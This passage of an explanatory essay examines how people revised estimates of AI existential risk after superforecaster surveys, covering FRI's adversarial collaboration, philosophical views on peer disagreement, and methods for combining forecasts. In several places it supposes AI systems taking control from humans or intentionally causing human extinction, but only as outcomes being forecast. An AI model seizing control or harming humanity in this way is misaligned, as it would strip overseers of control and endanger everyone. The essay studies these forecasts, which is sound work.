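Without the last factor he would have ended at 13.8%, so adjusting for the superforecasters' views lowered his estimate by 11 percentage points. He gave humility as his reason, since either he or they had to be wrong and he thought he probably was.

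Robins multiplied his probability by three numbers he called "Bayes factors", but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. Applied to the odds, his numbers would have given 3.8%. The difference is small in his case, but multiplying a probability by these factors can never give more than 9%, even for someone who starts out certain of doom.

It is also doubtful that he lowered an estimate he really held. Before writing the post, he believed the risk was between 1% and 5%, and his final answer fell in the middle of that range. The 30.63% was a step in his calculation. He warned readers that people who collect evidence and end up where they began may be fooling themselves.

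He also could have deferred to a better forecast, the XPT's median of 0.38% for extinction. Instead he used the 0.12% from FRI's adversarial collaboration and took it to mean that nearly all superforecasters were skeptics. But FRI had picked the skeptics in that project for their low estimates and, as one reader of his post pointed out, the views of such a group are weak evidence of what a random set of superforecasters would think. Still, the XPT's median is low enough that he might have applied the same discount.

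Robins later revised his two figures to 37.5% and 3.38%. In August 2026 he raised the second figure sharply in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. His inside view had risen only modestly, to 42.22%, but he no longer discounted it for the failure of past prophecies or for the calm of developers and officials. He now thought he had been naive to take their silence as reassurance, since people can see a danger and carry on anyway.

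He kept a discount for the superforecasters but reduced their weight to 60%, from what he described as 80% the year before. For their view he used a survey that FRI had carried out in May and June 2026. The median superforecaster in it gave a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. His new estimate was therefore:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% ≈ 17.42%

This is almost pure deference. He lowered his estimate by nearly 25 points using only the superforecasters' number and none of their arguments. The method of averaging matters just as much as the weight, which he calls largely arbitrary. If he had applied the same 60% weight to the logarithm of the odds, an option he mentions, he would have ended at about 5%.

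If Robins had left the superforecasters' weight at 80%, his new estimate would have been about 9.1%. Trusting them less added about 8 percentage points, more than all his other changes combined. He said he lowered their weight because their proven skill is on near-term, repeatable questions and because they had badly underestimated progress in AI, which a later section examines. He still trusts their forecasting ability more than his own.

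### People who kept their numbers

Michael Dickens noticed that reading the XPT's results, including the experts' 3%, had not changed his mind, even though he usually defers to forecasters. On most questions, he looks up the combined prediction on a forecasting site and more or less believes it. But in July 2025, in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%.

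Dickens's main reason was the familiar doubt about whether skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. He also found that the combined forecasts contradicted one another. In a 2023 survey, for example, AI experts gave a median 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. They gave 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, although that is only one of the ways it could happen. Dickens also suspected that people with very low estimates did not understand the problem of aligning AI, but admitted this suspicion might be biased. He called his own figures poorly thought out, but he didn't think the available forecasts were good enough to replace them.

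An XPT participant who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% during the tournament also reported that the results hardly changed their own forecast. By then they would have given a figure in the thirties. They thought the tournament's background material may have lowered other people's answers, because it mentioned Ord's estimate of 10% and a similar one from Carlsmith, and participants may have taken these as the most pessimistic answers a sensible person could give.

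One biology expert inside the tournament, who had little to add on AI, also deferred to the other participants' predictions. This may have been sensible, but it means that some of the XPT's answers about AI were not independent judgements.

Scott Alexander wrote in July 2023 that the study could have been designed to make him sweat, and he considered whether to lower his estimate. One option was to think the question through again and see whether he reached a different answer. Another was to act on the outside view, as a good citizen might, but keep his inside-view estimate unchanged so that other people would not count the same opinion twice.

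That worry about double counting is reasonable. Suppose ten people privately put the risk at 20%, and each moves halfway towards the superforecasters' 0.4% and announces about 10%. A reader who averages that 10% with the superforecasters' 0.4% will get about 5%. The reader meant to give the superforecasters half the weight but has given them three quarters.

Alexander also joked, in a passage that Dickens quotes, that both superforecasters and experts had seen the other side's numbers and refused to change their own, so they seemed to endorse refusing. The argument has some merit, since anyone who trusts the forecasters' judgement might also trust their judgement about how to treat disagreement. But they may just have been stubborn, and good forecasters aren't necessarily good examples of how to respond to disagreement.

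We can't tell from his later figures how much the tournament affected him, because he was answering different questions. In *My AI Opinions* he gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. If they did not, he gives a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. The combined chance is about 44%, if AI ever becomes that powerful.

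On alignment, he says the outside view can't shift his estimate in either direction. The specialists who know the subject best are mostly more pessimistic than he is, ordinary AI experts and the public are more optimistic, and he gives both sides about equal weight. He defers a little on timing, preferring the later of two forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons".

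### Why the concerned group's forecasts fell

The adversarial collaboration is a better test than blog posts because Rosenberg and colleagues published every participant's first and last forecasts, along with their reasons for any change. The eleven concerned participants could see the skeptics' far lower forecasts for eight weeks. If seeing low forecasts from good forecasters leads worried people to lower their own, these participants should have done so.

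Six of the eleven did lower their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Concerned participant | Start | End | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% | AI could take over without causing extinction |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | Growing public awareness made a slowdown or coordination more likely |
| 6 | 25% | 20% | People who matter were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
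| 7 | 22.9% | 17.5% | *Homo sapiens* had a less bleak record of wiping out related human species than expected |
| 8 | 21% | 18% | The EU and the US seemed somewhat likely to pass useful regulation |
| 11 | 4% | 2.4% | None given |

None of those who lowered their estimates mentioned the skeptics' numbers. The six reductions add up to 55 percentage points, and the three people who cited the response of governments or the public account for 38 of those. Participant 2, who made by far the largest change, cited a public statement about AI risk that many leading figures had just signed.

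The group's median fell from 25% to 20% because one person, Participant 6, lowered their forecast. The median of eleven forecasts is the sixth, and Participant 6 held that position both before and after. They became more hopeful because others had begun to take AI risk more seriously, so the fall doesn't show a move towards the skeptics' view that there was little to worry about.

Participant 1 came closest to being persuaded by the project itself. Forum discussions and the short forecasting exercises had made this person think more about futures in which AI takes control but people survive for a while or even indefinitely. For example, an AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or might keep some humans alive to trade with distant aliens. Participant 1 now gave a 10% chance of a takeover without extinction, which matches the 10 points this person had cut from the original forecast.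 Participant 1 had become less sure that everyone would die but was apparently just as worried about losing control to AI.

Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because the other side's numbers may have influenced participants who didn't notice it or didn't want to admit it. One of the six gave no reason. But the five who did named specific things that had changed their minds, and the other five members of the group, with forecasts from 9% to 35%, didn't change their forecasts.

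### Skeptics who looked at other people's views

Three participants cited other people's beliefs about the risk as a reason for changing their forecasts. All three were skeptics, and they raised their forecasts for that reason.

The clearest example is Participant 19, who started at 0.1% and cut this to 0.01% without explanation. The participant then doubled the forecast to 0.02% because most people's forecasts were higher, and wrote, "Wisdom of the crowds." The final forecast was still a fifth of the original.

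Participant 12 raised one part of their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence with someone who turned out to be much more worried than expected. The increase probably reflected both argument and deference. Participant 12 later came to think that regulation would slow AI by restricting open-source work, and finished at 2%, down from 3%.

Only Participant 18 ended with a higher estimate, up from 0.1% to 0.2%. This was partly because they had learned more about how worried some AI developers were, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and partly because they had noticed that the definition of catastrophe covered more cases than they first thought.

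Participant 21, a skeptic, raised their forecast by reasoning much as Carlsmith had. They had put the risk at 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million, but then said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upwards. To be consistent, they multiplied it by ten. They later raised it again, to 0.0001%, but admitted that there was very little logic behind the second change.

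These changes are tiny in percentage points, and three people are too few to show a general pattern. But the only people recorded as deferring in this project had low estimates and raised them. That doesn't fit the idea that the forecasters' low numbers led worried people to lower their estimates.

### Whom participants said they would follow

The cruxes about other people changing their minds by 2030 show how much each group's estimate depended on the people it trusted. The median skeptic saw a 5% chance that the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%, and expected to raise their own from 0.1% to 1% if it did.

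These medians do not all come from the same person, but we can make a rough calculation by treating them as one imaginary skeptic's estimates. A 5% chance of holding a 1% estimate contributes 0.05 percentage points, half of the original 0.1%. So half of the skeptic's estimate comes from futures where superforecasters have become worried by 2030. If they have not, the estimate should fall to about 0.05%.

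Rosenberg and colleagues discarded four people's forecasts on this question, more than on any other, because the forecasts broke the rules of probability or implied an implausible certainty. To test how much its ranking depended on the eleven skeptics it had chosen, FRI repeatedly drew new groups of eleven at random from their answers. The superforecaster question ranked above each of the other questions in about three quarters of these draws, so it would probably rank first for people like these skeptics.

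The median member of the concerned group expected to lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if the named alignment researchers halved their own, and gave that halving a 20% chance. By the same rough calculation, the member's estimate would rise to about 30% if the halving did not happen. This question ranked second of 37 for this group and stayed near the top in almost all of FRI's random draws.

Many of the worried participants were therefore willing to revise their own estimates if other people changed their minds. A 19-point drop would be nearly four times the fall in their median during the project. But the question of whether superforecasters would become more worried ranked only 21st for them.

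The median concerned participant gave that a 30% chance and expected to go from 25% to only 28% if it happened. If superforecasters stay unworried, the same participant should therefore go down slightly:

(25% − 0.3 × 28%) / 0.7 ≈ 23.7%

By this estimate, if superforecasters kept giving low forecasts until 2030, a typical concerned participant would lower their own estimate by little more than one percentage point.

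## How far should a lower aggregate move someone who disagrees with it?

A drop of one percentage point is a small concession to people with a strong forecasting record. Whether it is too small depends on how much weight you should give someone who has considered the same question and disagrees with you. Philosophers have debated this for decades, and their answers range from moving most of the way toward the other person's view to hardly moving at all.

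Suppose you put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and then learn that the median superforecaster in the XPT put it at 0.38%. You have read their arguments and don't find them convincing. What should your estimate be now?

### The case for meeting halfway

Suppose you and a friend are about to watch a horse race, and you think the two of you are equally good at judging a close finish. You see Horse A win, and she sees Horse B win. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should consider each of you equally likely to be right. He thinks favoring your own answer would have an absurd consequence. If you could reasonably be 70% confident in your answer whenever you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, without ever finding out who won a race.

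Under his "equal weight view", when you discover a disagreement, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right in a disagreement of that kind. "Beforehand" means setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question, but you can still consider the circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think clearly in hot weather, and the day is hot, you can favour your own answer. The same rule applies to advisers who are better or worse than you. You should defer to them in proportion to how likely you thought they were to be right.

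Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, uses the example of a restaurant bill to reach a similar conclusion. Two friends often split the bill in their heads, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. If one now gets $43 a head and the other gets $45, he thinks they should give the two answers about equal credence. He says much the same about two meteorologists with the same data and equally good records, one of whom puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Each should move towards the other, because a colleague's different answer is a chance to correct a mistake you can't see in your own reasoning.

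Christensen argues against the view that both answers are reasonable and everyone can keep their own. He imagines two equally good doctors who disagree about a dying patient. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is only 35% confident in it. If the first doctor admits that the evidence supports both opinions equally well, he can hardly order the treatment just because the 65% is his own.

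This approach depends on a rule that Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, calls Independence. When you decide how much another person's opinion is worth, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led you to your own. You would break this rule if you concluded that the forecasters misunderstood the arguments only because they said 0.38%. You could still object that their record only covers questions that resolve within about two years, because someone who thought AI was harmless could make the same point.

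The obvious objection to equal weight is that everyone would have to suspend judgement on nearly every important question in politics and philosophy, because well-informed people disagree about them. Elga replies with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about whether humans have souls, how doctors should treat dying infants, and what rights people have. So even before considering abortion, Ann doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. If Ann sets aside these connected questions as well, Elga thinks she has no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is.

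Disagreement about AI risk resembles both the restaurant bill case and the abortion case. As with the bill, you can judge the superforecasters' record without taking any view on AI, because they earned it on elections and gold prices. But as with abortion, the worried participants and the skeptics in FRI's 2023 project also disagreed about neighbouring questions, such as what goals an AI would have and how quickly it would become dominant. Someone who thinks the forecasters are wrong about all of these questions can use Elga's defence.

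Anyone whose false beliefs fit together can use that defence, and Elga accepts that in practice it means deferring most to people who already share your views. He adds that the equal weight view still requires much more deference than most people show. Christensen also mentions an objection to the defence. If Ann believes that honesty, intelligence and knowledge of the arguments lead people to the right answer, she can judge Beth on those qualities alone. The objection seems stronger for forecasting than for ethics, because a scored record measures how often someone gets answers right, at least on short-range questions.

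Elga also considers an adviser who lacks information that you have. If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5% without knowing that you have seeded the clouds, you should adopt the probability she would give if she knew. Similarly, someone who thinks the superforecasters hadn't heard the case for AI risk should ask what they would forecast after hearing it. The two follow-up studies give a partial answer, since the forecasters who examined that case at length still ended with median estimates of 1% or less.

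### What your own reasons are worth

Equal weight seems unfair to anyone who got the answer right. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two people with the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One says 20% and the other says 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, and the person who made no mistake has to move as far as the one who did. In another case, the evidence supports 30%, but one person says 70% and the other says 90%. On the equal weight view, it is now reasonable for both to believe 80%, even though they have only averaged two mistaken estimates.

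Kelly's alternative is the "total evidence view", on which what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the conclusions other people drew from it. He describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues, who each independently decide that it is unsound. Although the proof is correct, she should become less confident, because even a careful person can miss an error. She should lose some confidence after the first colleague disagrees. Otherwise she could dismiss each colleague in turn and end up as certain as she began.

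Kelly thinks Elga's horse-race argument only works against people who always favour their own answers. On the total evidence view, whoever judged the evidence worse in a particular case should move further. But the two people usually can't tell which of them that was. If you tell a worried researcher and a superforecaster to follow this rule, both are likely to stay where they are.

Kelly's view is more helpful for deciding how much weight to give other people's opinions in a particular case. If a friend says that your share of a restaurant bill is more than the whole bill, your direct evidence that she is wrong is so strong that her opinion counts for almost nothing. When the direct evidence is weak, the opinions of capable people can outweigh it. The case for a 25% risk depends on disputed judgements about AI systems more capable than any that exist, and nobody can check it line by line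 as they could a proof. By Kelly's standard, someone who believes that figure has to adjust more in response to disagreement than the mathematician does. The same is true of someone who believes 0.38%, since nobody can check the case for that number line by line either.

### Counting yourself as one among many

Gregory Lewis takes a stricter view in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that you should almost always give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one other person who is equally good at judging the question. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is just as good with trees, is 40% sure. Oliver hasn't seen the tree but knows both numbers, so his best estimate is 60%. Lewis thinks Adam should also say 60%. Adam knows his own reasons and Oliver doesn't, but Adam's 80% already reflects those reasons, so giving them extra weight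 would count them twice.

A statistical argument also favors moving toward the aggregate. When people's errors are independent and have no common bias, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of ten guesses is about three times as accurate as one guess. If the others are much more accurate than you, even equal weight is too much for your own guess. Lewis compares equal weighting in that case to averaging a sundial with an atomic clock.

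People often respond to a consensus they dislike by pointing out the experts' faults. Lewis responds by asking, "How are you better?" Neither superforecasters nor the person who says 25% has a track record on century-long questions. To prefer your own number, you need an advantage over the superforecasters, such as a better understanding of AI, that outweighs their advantages over you.

Modesty also requires you to choose which group to defer to, and the choice makes a large difference here. If you join the 88 superforecasters, your 25% becomes one of 89 estimates. Suppose each of the others gave the median of 0.38%. The average is then about 0.7%. If you instead join the 30 or so AI experts, whose median was 3%, the same rough calculation gives about 3.7%.

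Lewis discusses a similar problem from the early 1940s. Explosives experts would have said that a vastly more powerful bomb was not coming, while physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said it was. One of his suggestions is to check whether the two groups have talked and whether members of one adopted the other's view. In the XPT the two groups talked for months and hardly anyone changed sides, so this test doesn't settle which group to follow.

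Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many capable philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who accepts it has to become less confident in it. Lewis admits that views like his are in the minority and proposes exempting modesty from its own advice, which is a rather awkward fix, as he more or less concedes. The objection is a reason to be less sure that the forecasters deserve equal weight, but it doesn't justify giving them no weight at all.

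Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, argues against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He believes a good reasoner uses all the available evidence, including detailed evidence about how well they and other people think, and that modesty throws most of this away. In his view, even if you have studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them, a modest person has to describe you only as someone who thinks their own reasoning is good, and every crank fits that description too.

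To show where this leads, he applies the same rule to sleep. People who are dreaming usually believe they are awake. If you could consider only your belief that you are awake, and not how different being awake is from dreaming, you would have to conclude there was about a one-in-three chance you were asleep now. He also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. If they can reject the majority view there, they are using their own judgement about when to defer, and he sees no reason why others can't do the same.

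The sleep example shows that some self-knowledge is good enough to rely on, not that people know how good they are at forecasting AI. You have plenty of evidence that you are awake, but nobody has scored your forecasts about 2100. Lewis adds that even the best contrarians he knows of are wrong more often than right when they reject a consensus. Yudkowsky says he hasn't seen modest people do any better than others. Neither man gives a count of cases to support his impression.

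In practice Yudkowsky does sometimes defer. He once spent a couple of months writing a lesson on sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised finding some volunteers and improvising one. He still thought he was more likely to be right, but the lesson failed. Since then he has been slower to disagree with her, particularly when she has heard his reasons and is unconvinced. When Lewis posted his essay on the forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, a reader warned that Yudkowsky's criticism applied to more than Lewis's strict version of modesty. Yudkowsky objects to deferring to people because of their status or numbers, without checking how reliable they are on the question at hand. If you follow his approach, how far you should move from 25% depends mainly on how reliable the superforecasters' judgements about AI are.

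### Turning a weight into a number

Even after you have decided how much weight the forecasters deserve, you still need a way to combine the two numbers. The simplest is a weighted average of the probabilities. If your estimate is *p*, theirs is *a*, and you give them weight *w*, the new estimate is

*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *p*

The other common method averages the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and 0.38% means odds of about 1 to 262. With equal weights, you multiply 3 by 262 and take the square root, which is about 28. The new odds are 1 to 28, or 3.4%. For other weights, the formula is

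log-odds of new estimate = *w* × log-odds of *a* + (1 − *w*) × log-odds of *p*

The choice of method can matter as much as the weight:

| Weight on the forecasters | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 0.9% |

The methods give such different results because one of the probabilities is close to zero. When you average probabilities, it hardly matters how small a very small one is. If the forecasters had said 0.0038%, a hundred times less, the equal-weight average would only fall from 12.7% to 12.5%. On the log-odds scale, going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is about as large a step as going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, so the same hundredfold drop would take the log-odds average from 3.4% to about 0.35%.

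Averaging probabilities makes sense if you think one side is basically right but don't know which. Suppose the forecasters' estimate of 0.38% and your estimate of 25% are equally likely to be right. Your overall probability is then 12.7%. Putting a weight of 0.2 on the forecasters' estimate would mean giving them a one-in-five chance of being right. This method is close to Elga's idea of deferring in proportion to the chance that your adviser is right, although he says that his view does not in general amount to simple averaging.

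Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both numbers are imperfect readings of the same evidence, and people's mistakes tend to multiply the odds by some factor. Suppose these mistakes are independent and don't lean in either direction. If your typical error on the log-odds scale is *s* and theirs is *t*, the most accurate weight to give them is

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

If your typical error on this question equals that of the superforecasters' median, the median gets a weight of 0.5. If you give it a weight of 0.2, you are claiming that its typical error is twice yours. That claim might be true, but defending it requires a good answer to Lewis's question.

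If you average probabilities with equal weights, you can never fall below half your original estimate, however good the evidence for a lower one. Averaging log-odds is very sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities that people can barely tell apart. For example, one skeptic in FRI's project moved from one in a hundred million to one in a million. If you had averaged your 25% with that person's forecast in log-odds, the change would have raised your own estimate tenfold, from about 0.006% to 0.06%. Using the median of a large group reduces this problem.

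No kind of averaging works in every case. Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident that a dose is correct and asks an equally good colleague, who independently arrives at 96%. The first doctor should become more confident, because the colleague has confirmed the answer, but averaging would slightly lower that confidence.

It therefore helps to check any formula's result by asking how much more likely the forecasters were to give a low number if the risk is small than if catastrophe is coming. By Bayes' rule, you divide your odds of catastrophe by that ratio. To go from 25% to 20.1%, you have to think a low number was about 1.3 times as likely in the safe case. Going to 12.7% takes a ratio of 2.3, and going to 3.4% takes a ratio of about 9. A ratio of 9 assumes that the forecasters are quite good at telling a safe future from a dangerous one.

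### If you expected the low number

Carlsmith changed his estimate only a little, partly because, looking back, he thought he had largely expected the superforecasters to give lower estimates than his. The same reasoning applies to your 25%, which has to equal the average of the estimates you might hold after seeing the result, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

Suppose you were 85% sure that the forecasters would give lower numbers than yours, and would have gone up from 25% to 30% if they hadn't. Call your new estimate after a low result *x*:

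0.85 × *x* + 0.15 × 30% = 25%

This gives *x* = 24.1%, a fall of less than one point. If you had been only 50% sure of the result, your estimate would have to fall to 20%. A result you expected changes your estimate little because you had already allowed for it.

"Lower than mine" is a broad prediction, though. If you had expected the forecasters to say 5%, 0.38% would still be a surprise. Suppose your own estimate was 25%. You gave a 15% chance to a result above 10%, which would have raised your estimate to 30%, a 60% chance to a result between 1% and 10%, which would have left it unchanged, and a 25% chance to a result below 1%. To be consistent, you would have to lower your estimate to 22% after a result below 1%.

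If a lower forecast moves you only slightly, you must also think the forecasters were about as likely to come in lower than you whether or not catastrophe is on its way. In the 85% example, this means you think the chance was 82% if it is and 86% if it isn't. You may be right, but you need a reason other than having predicted the result. Writing the prediction down in advance also helps, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they knew what would happen.

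This method gives 24.1%, while equal averaging gives 12.7% or 3.4%, because the 25% means something different in each. In the averaging formulas, it is the estimate you reach from your own reasoning alone. In the calculation above, it already includes your expectations about what other people think. Someone whose own reasoning gives 40%, but who has lowered their estimate to 25% because many thoughtful people are less worried, has made most of the adjustment before the forecasters publish anything. If your 25% comes only from your own reasoning, you haven't yet adjusted for other people's views, even if you knew they would disagree.

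### Counting the same opinion twice

The 0.38% comes from 88 people, but as Kelly puts it, "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost everyone of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about language, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen didn't believe all these people had worked it out for themselves. When students believe something because their teacher does, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the teacher's opinion.

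A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. If *n* people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the errors of 88 forecasters have a correlation of 0.1, their average is about as informative as that of nine independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number is about two. Nobody can measure the correlation for a question about 2100, but the superforecasters know each other well and spent months in the same discussions, so their errors are probably correlated. The worried side has the same problem, since many of its members have read the same few books and go to the same meetups.

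Deference makes this worse when people don't say that they are deferring, because anyone who averages their numbers counts some opinions twice. It can also slow a crowd's progress toward the right answer. One reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn, each mixing the average of the earlier guesses with their own observation. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight, because the early guesses kept more of their influence. If everyone's guess is 80% crowd average and 20% their own observation, the first person's guess still makes up about 43% of the average after a hundred people have spoken, compared with 1% if nobody defers.

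Lewis's solution to double counting is to keep two estimates, one based on your own reasoning and one that also takes everyone else's views into account. You give the first in discussions, so that other people can combine it with theirs, and use the second when you have to act. Scott Alexander considered much the same compromise. Lewis also cites the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories in public but thinks that if he were dictator, he should carry out the policy most economists favour.

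Keeping two estimates also addresses a general worry about modesty, which is that if everyone adopted the consensus, nobody would look for arguments that might show it was wrong. A researcher can work on the assumption that the risk is 25% while admitting that, all things considered, it is probably lower.

This is hard to do, however. Lewis doubts that many people can devote their lives to an idea they think is probably mistaken, and suspects that good research may require some overconfidence. The independent estimate is also never completely independent, because people can't forget the numbers they have already seen. And when people give only one estimate, as did the biology expert in the XPT who deferred to other participants on AI, it is easy to confuse the two kinds.

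Robins avoided this confusion in August 2026 by publishing both his inside view of 42.22% and his final estimate of 17.42%. Anyone who thinks he gave the superforecasters too much weight can start from his inside view and apply a different weight. Averaging the probabilities the same way, but with a weight of 20% instead of 60%, gives about 34%.

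## How firm are the low numbers?

Most of the calculations above used the median superforecaster's forecast of a 0.38% chance of human extinction by 2100. FRI could reasonably have asked about a different outcome, worded the question differently, summarised the answers another way or recruited other forecasters. Some of these choices would hardly have changed the result, but others could have changed it by a factor of ten or more.

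### Extinction and everything short of it

Extinction is harder to cause than any lesser disaster, so it gets the lowest probability. The XPT's superforecasters thought AI was nearly six times as likely to cause a catastrophe as extinction. Neither forecast covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI.

Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 6% chance that humanity would die out or lose most of its potential by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. On a similar assumption, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. The broader outcome and the extra century could account for that difference. It is harder to explain why Good Judgment's panel gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 when the XPT's superforecasters, in the survey after the tournament, gave only 13%. The definitions may have differed, but a threefold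 gap between the two panels is a reason to give little weight to small differences between their numbers.

The choice of outcome matters even more for the skeptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration, who ended with a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups about a wider set of severe outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. An outcome counted whether AI caused it directly or people caused it by misusing AI.

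| When a severe outcome happens | Concerned group, median | Skeptic group, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' 7.6% is about 60 times their figure for existential catastrophe. Over a thousand years, the two groups almost agree. The table is only a rough guide, because each median comes from a separate ranking of the answers. For example, the skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, but their median for the whole thousand years is 30%.

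The skeptics place a substantial share of the danger in this century and the next. Their 7.6% before 2100 works out to about 0.1 percentage points a year, and their 12% for the following century to slightly more. After 2200 the rate drops to about 0.02 points a year.

The 30% also doesn't mean the skeptics think AI is likely to turn on its makers. Their medians for the three ways AI could cause extinction by 2100 total only 0.06%. They gave 4% to a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI, which is twice the concerned group's median and higher than at least three quarters of that group's answers. But they gave 0.02% to an AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 12%.

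The right comparison depends on what your own number covers. If your 25% is for extinction, the skeptics' wider survey gives you no reason to think your views are closer than they seemed. If it includes any future that AI makes miserable, the comparable figure is 7.6%, and you disagree by a factor of three rather than 200.

### Percentages or odds

FRI also asked 912 college graduates from the general public the extinction questions. Their median answer was a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' figure and the AI experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in an interview that he first wondered whether the tournament had taught him anything that a survey of random people online would not have.

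FRI then asked the same people the question in a different form. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". This time, the median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%. The median for extinction from all causes fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

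Karger thinks many people can't tell these small probabilities apart, and write 2% when they mean "very unlikely". He mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer she was an optimist about AI. When asked whether the chance of extinction was zero, she said it was maybe 15%.

But the much lower answers aren't necessarily better. When FRI repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number still on the list. Also, the XPT's figure for natural causes alone was about 1 in 25,000, which has some support from the geological record. The public's figure for all causes combined, 1 in 15 million, is 600 times lower, so the examples probably led people to answer too low.

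Examples can also push an estimate up. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. As Karger says, one success doesn't show that the method works in general. An experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov had found early signs that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers about rare events, but it had included only a few hundred people.

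In September 2024, Karger said FRI had not yet tried the lightning-style examples on superforecasters or experts. If answering in percentages inflated their estimates too, both 0.38% and 3% overstate what they believed. The effect was probably weaker for superforecasters, who work with probabilities all the time. At least a tenth of them gave AI extinction less than one chance in five million, so those forecasters were able to express very small numbers as percentages. But even a weaker effect could matter. If answering in odds lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of ten, it would fall from 0.38% to 0.038%.

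Public estimates are unstable even when people aren't asked to answer in odds. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

XPT participants may also have anchored on earlier estimates, meaning they stayed too close to numbers they had just seen. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven such estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. One worried participant thought the list had discouraged people from going above 10%. But the list could equally have raised the answers of people who would otherwise have written one in a million.

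Each group's median depends on the people near the middle. The superforecasters near the middle ended far below most of the numbers on the list, so any pull on them was probably upward. The AI experts' first median was 6%, close to the 5% that kept appearing. Some experts may have had no firm view and settled near the list, while others may have held back a much higher number, so the likely direction of the bias is less clear for them than for the superforecasters.

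### When answers differ by factors of a million

At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the eleven skeptics' estimates ranged from 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, to 3%. Their median was 0.1% and their mean was 0.54%. The highest estimate accounts for about half of that mean, which would be about 0.29% without it.

If the person who said one in a billion had said 0.1% instead, the mean would have risen by less than 0.01 percentage points. But the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the answers, would have been about three and a half times as high.

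Grilo (2024) made the same comparison in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* for the whole XPT, with superforecasters and experts together. He converted each forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 into a constant yearly risk. The last column shows what each yearly risk adds up to over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

| Way of summarising | Yearly risk | Same risk over 78 years |
|---|---|---|
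| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.4% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |

All three summaries use the same forecasts, but the highest is about 22 times the lowest. The forecasts themselves differ far more, with the yearly risk at the 95th percentile 489,000 times the risk at the 5th.

These figures leave out seven people, six of them superforecasters, who put the risk at exactly zero. Grilo excluded them because nobody can be infinitely confident that AI won't cause extinction, though he suspects they meant only that the chance was astronomically low. Including a single zero would have made the geometric mean zero.

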